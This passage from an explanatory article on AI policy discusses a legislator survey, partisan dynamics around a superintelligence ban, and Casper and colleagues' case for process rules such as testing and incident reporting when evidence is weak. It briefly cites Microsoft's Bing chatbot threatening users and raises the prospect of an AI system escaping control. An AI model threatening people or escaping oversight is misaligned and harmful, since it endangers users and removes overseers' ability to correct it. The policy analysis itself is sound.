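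The survey found a similar pattern. Of the 129 legislators who answered, 65% wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. Support for making companies assess the risks of some AI products was lower, at 45%, but also similar across the parties. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans.

Only about 2% of the legislators invited took part, so those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. The four case studies covered only bills that passed, so they could miss bills that party conflict stopped. All of this happened before AI companies and their critics spent tens of millions of dollars on elections. The triggers are a plausible guide to what might go wrong, but we can't use the survey to predict how the parties would vote now.

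A warning about extinction may avoid the first trigger, because the subject has not traditionally been associated with either party. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed a 2025 letter calling for a ban on superintelligence. But a ban is a very strong form of government regulation, and the American bill comes from two well-known politicians on the left. A Republican office could dismiss it based on their names alone. Miotti says ControlAI has shown its own draft to offices in both parties, which makes sense if it can find a Republican sponsor before the issue becomes partisan.

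Republicans in the survey gave more weight to the views of companies than Democrats did, but the two parties were about equally willing to listen to academics on specific questions about ethics or security. An independent researcher may therefore be a better witness for an AI testing law than a campaigner or a company executive.

### How much evidence should a legislator demand?

A legislator may understand the warning, trust the witness and still refuse to act without stronger evidence. In 2024 Representative Zoe Lofgren and other California members of Congress objected to SB 1047 partly because they saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Governor Newsom also called for an evidence-based approach when he vetoed the bill.

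In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that this standard can prevent governments from ever getting the evidence. AI companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to publish. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Past evidence can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew successfully nine times before it broke apart during its tenth launch.

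Casper and colleagues propose treating two kinds of rule differently. Substantive rules, such as a ban on a food ingredient, limit what a company may do. Process rules, such as a requirement to print nutrition labels, govern how a company works or what it must disclose. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to delay substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing information.

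They list 15 such measures, including registration of advanced models, risk assessments by independent experts, whistleblower protection and reporting of serious incidents. By their count, the United States and the UK each fully met only one as of February 2025, by having a government institute to study AI. The later laws in California and Illinois cover several of the others for companies that operate there.

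The opposing case is stronger than a demand for delay. Casper and colleagues quote an article by 17 researchers who say the evidence must be strong when a policy is "highly committal", meaning hard to reverse or damaging if wrong. They also quote the investor Martin Casado, who wants to know what dangers AI poses beyond those of existing computer systems before governments write special rules for it. A government that acts on a guess may restrict the wrong models or protect large companies from smaller rivals, and the rule may be hard to repeal.

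Speculative risks can also support opposite policies. One adviser might say that without a ban, a company will build a system nobody can control. Another might say that a ban will slow careful countries and let a reckless one build it first. If a small, unmeasured chance of catastrophe were enough to justify a policy, it would justify both passing the ban and rejecting it. Legislators therefore need reasons to think one scenario is more likely than the other.

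Casper and colleagues compare today's calls for more evidence with those of the tobacco industry, and note that five of the 17 researchers had business affiliations that the article didn't list. Readers should know about such affiliations, but having one doesn't make a researcher's argument wrong. The tobacco comparison is also imperfect, because by 1965 doctors had strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, whereas the evidence that AI could cause human extinction still consists mostly of arguments, forecasts and much smaller incidents.

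Process rules also have drawbacks. Casper and colleagues reasonably describe the cost of registering a model as negligible, but an annual audit costs more and could give false reassurance. Even so, their distinction removes much of the disagreement. The 17 researchers also favoured incident reporting and monitoring, but didn't say how regulators should bring them about.

Among the proposals in Congress and Parliament, independent testing is mainly a process rule, so doubts about extinction are a poor reason to oppose it. A power to halt a model is substantive, and a ban on superintelligence is even more so. The argument for gathering evidence doesn't by itself support either. ControlAI would reply that waiting is also risky, because decisive evidence might arrive only after a system had escaped control. Legislators who find both points convincing could pass a testing law now that specifies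 which results would lead to stricter limits.
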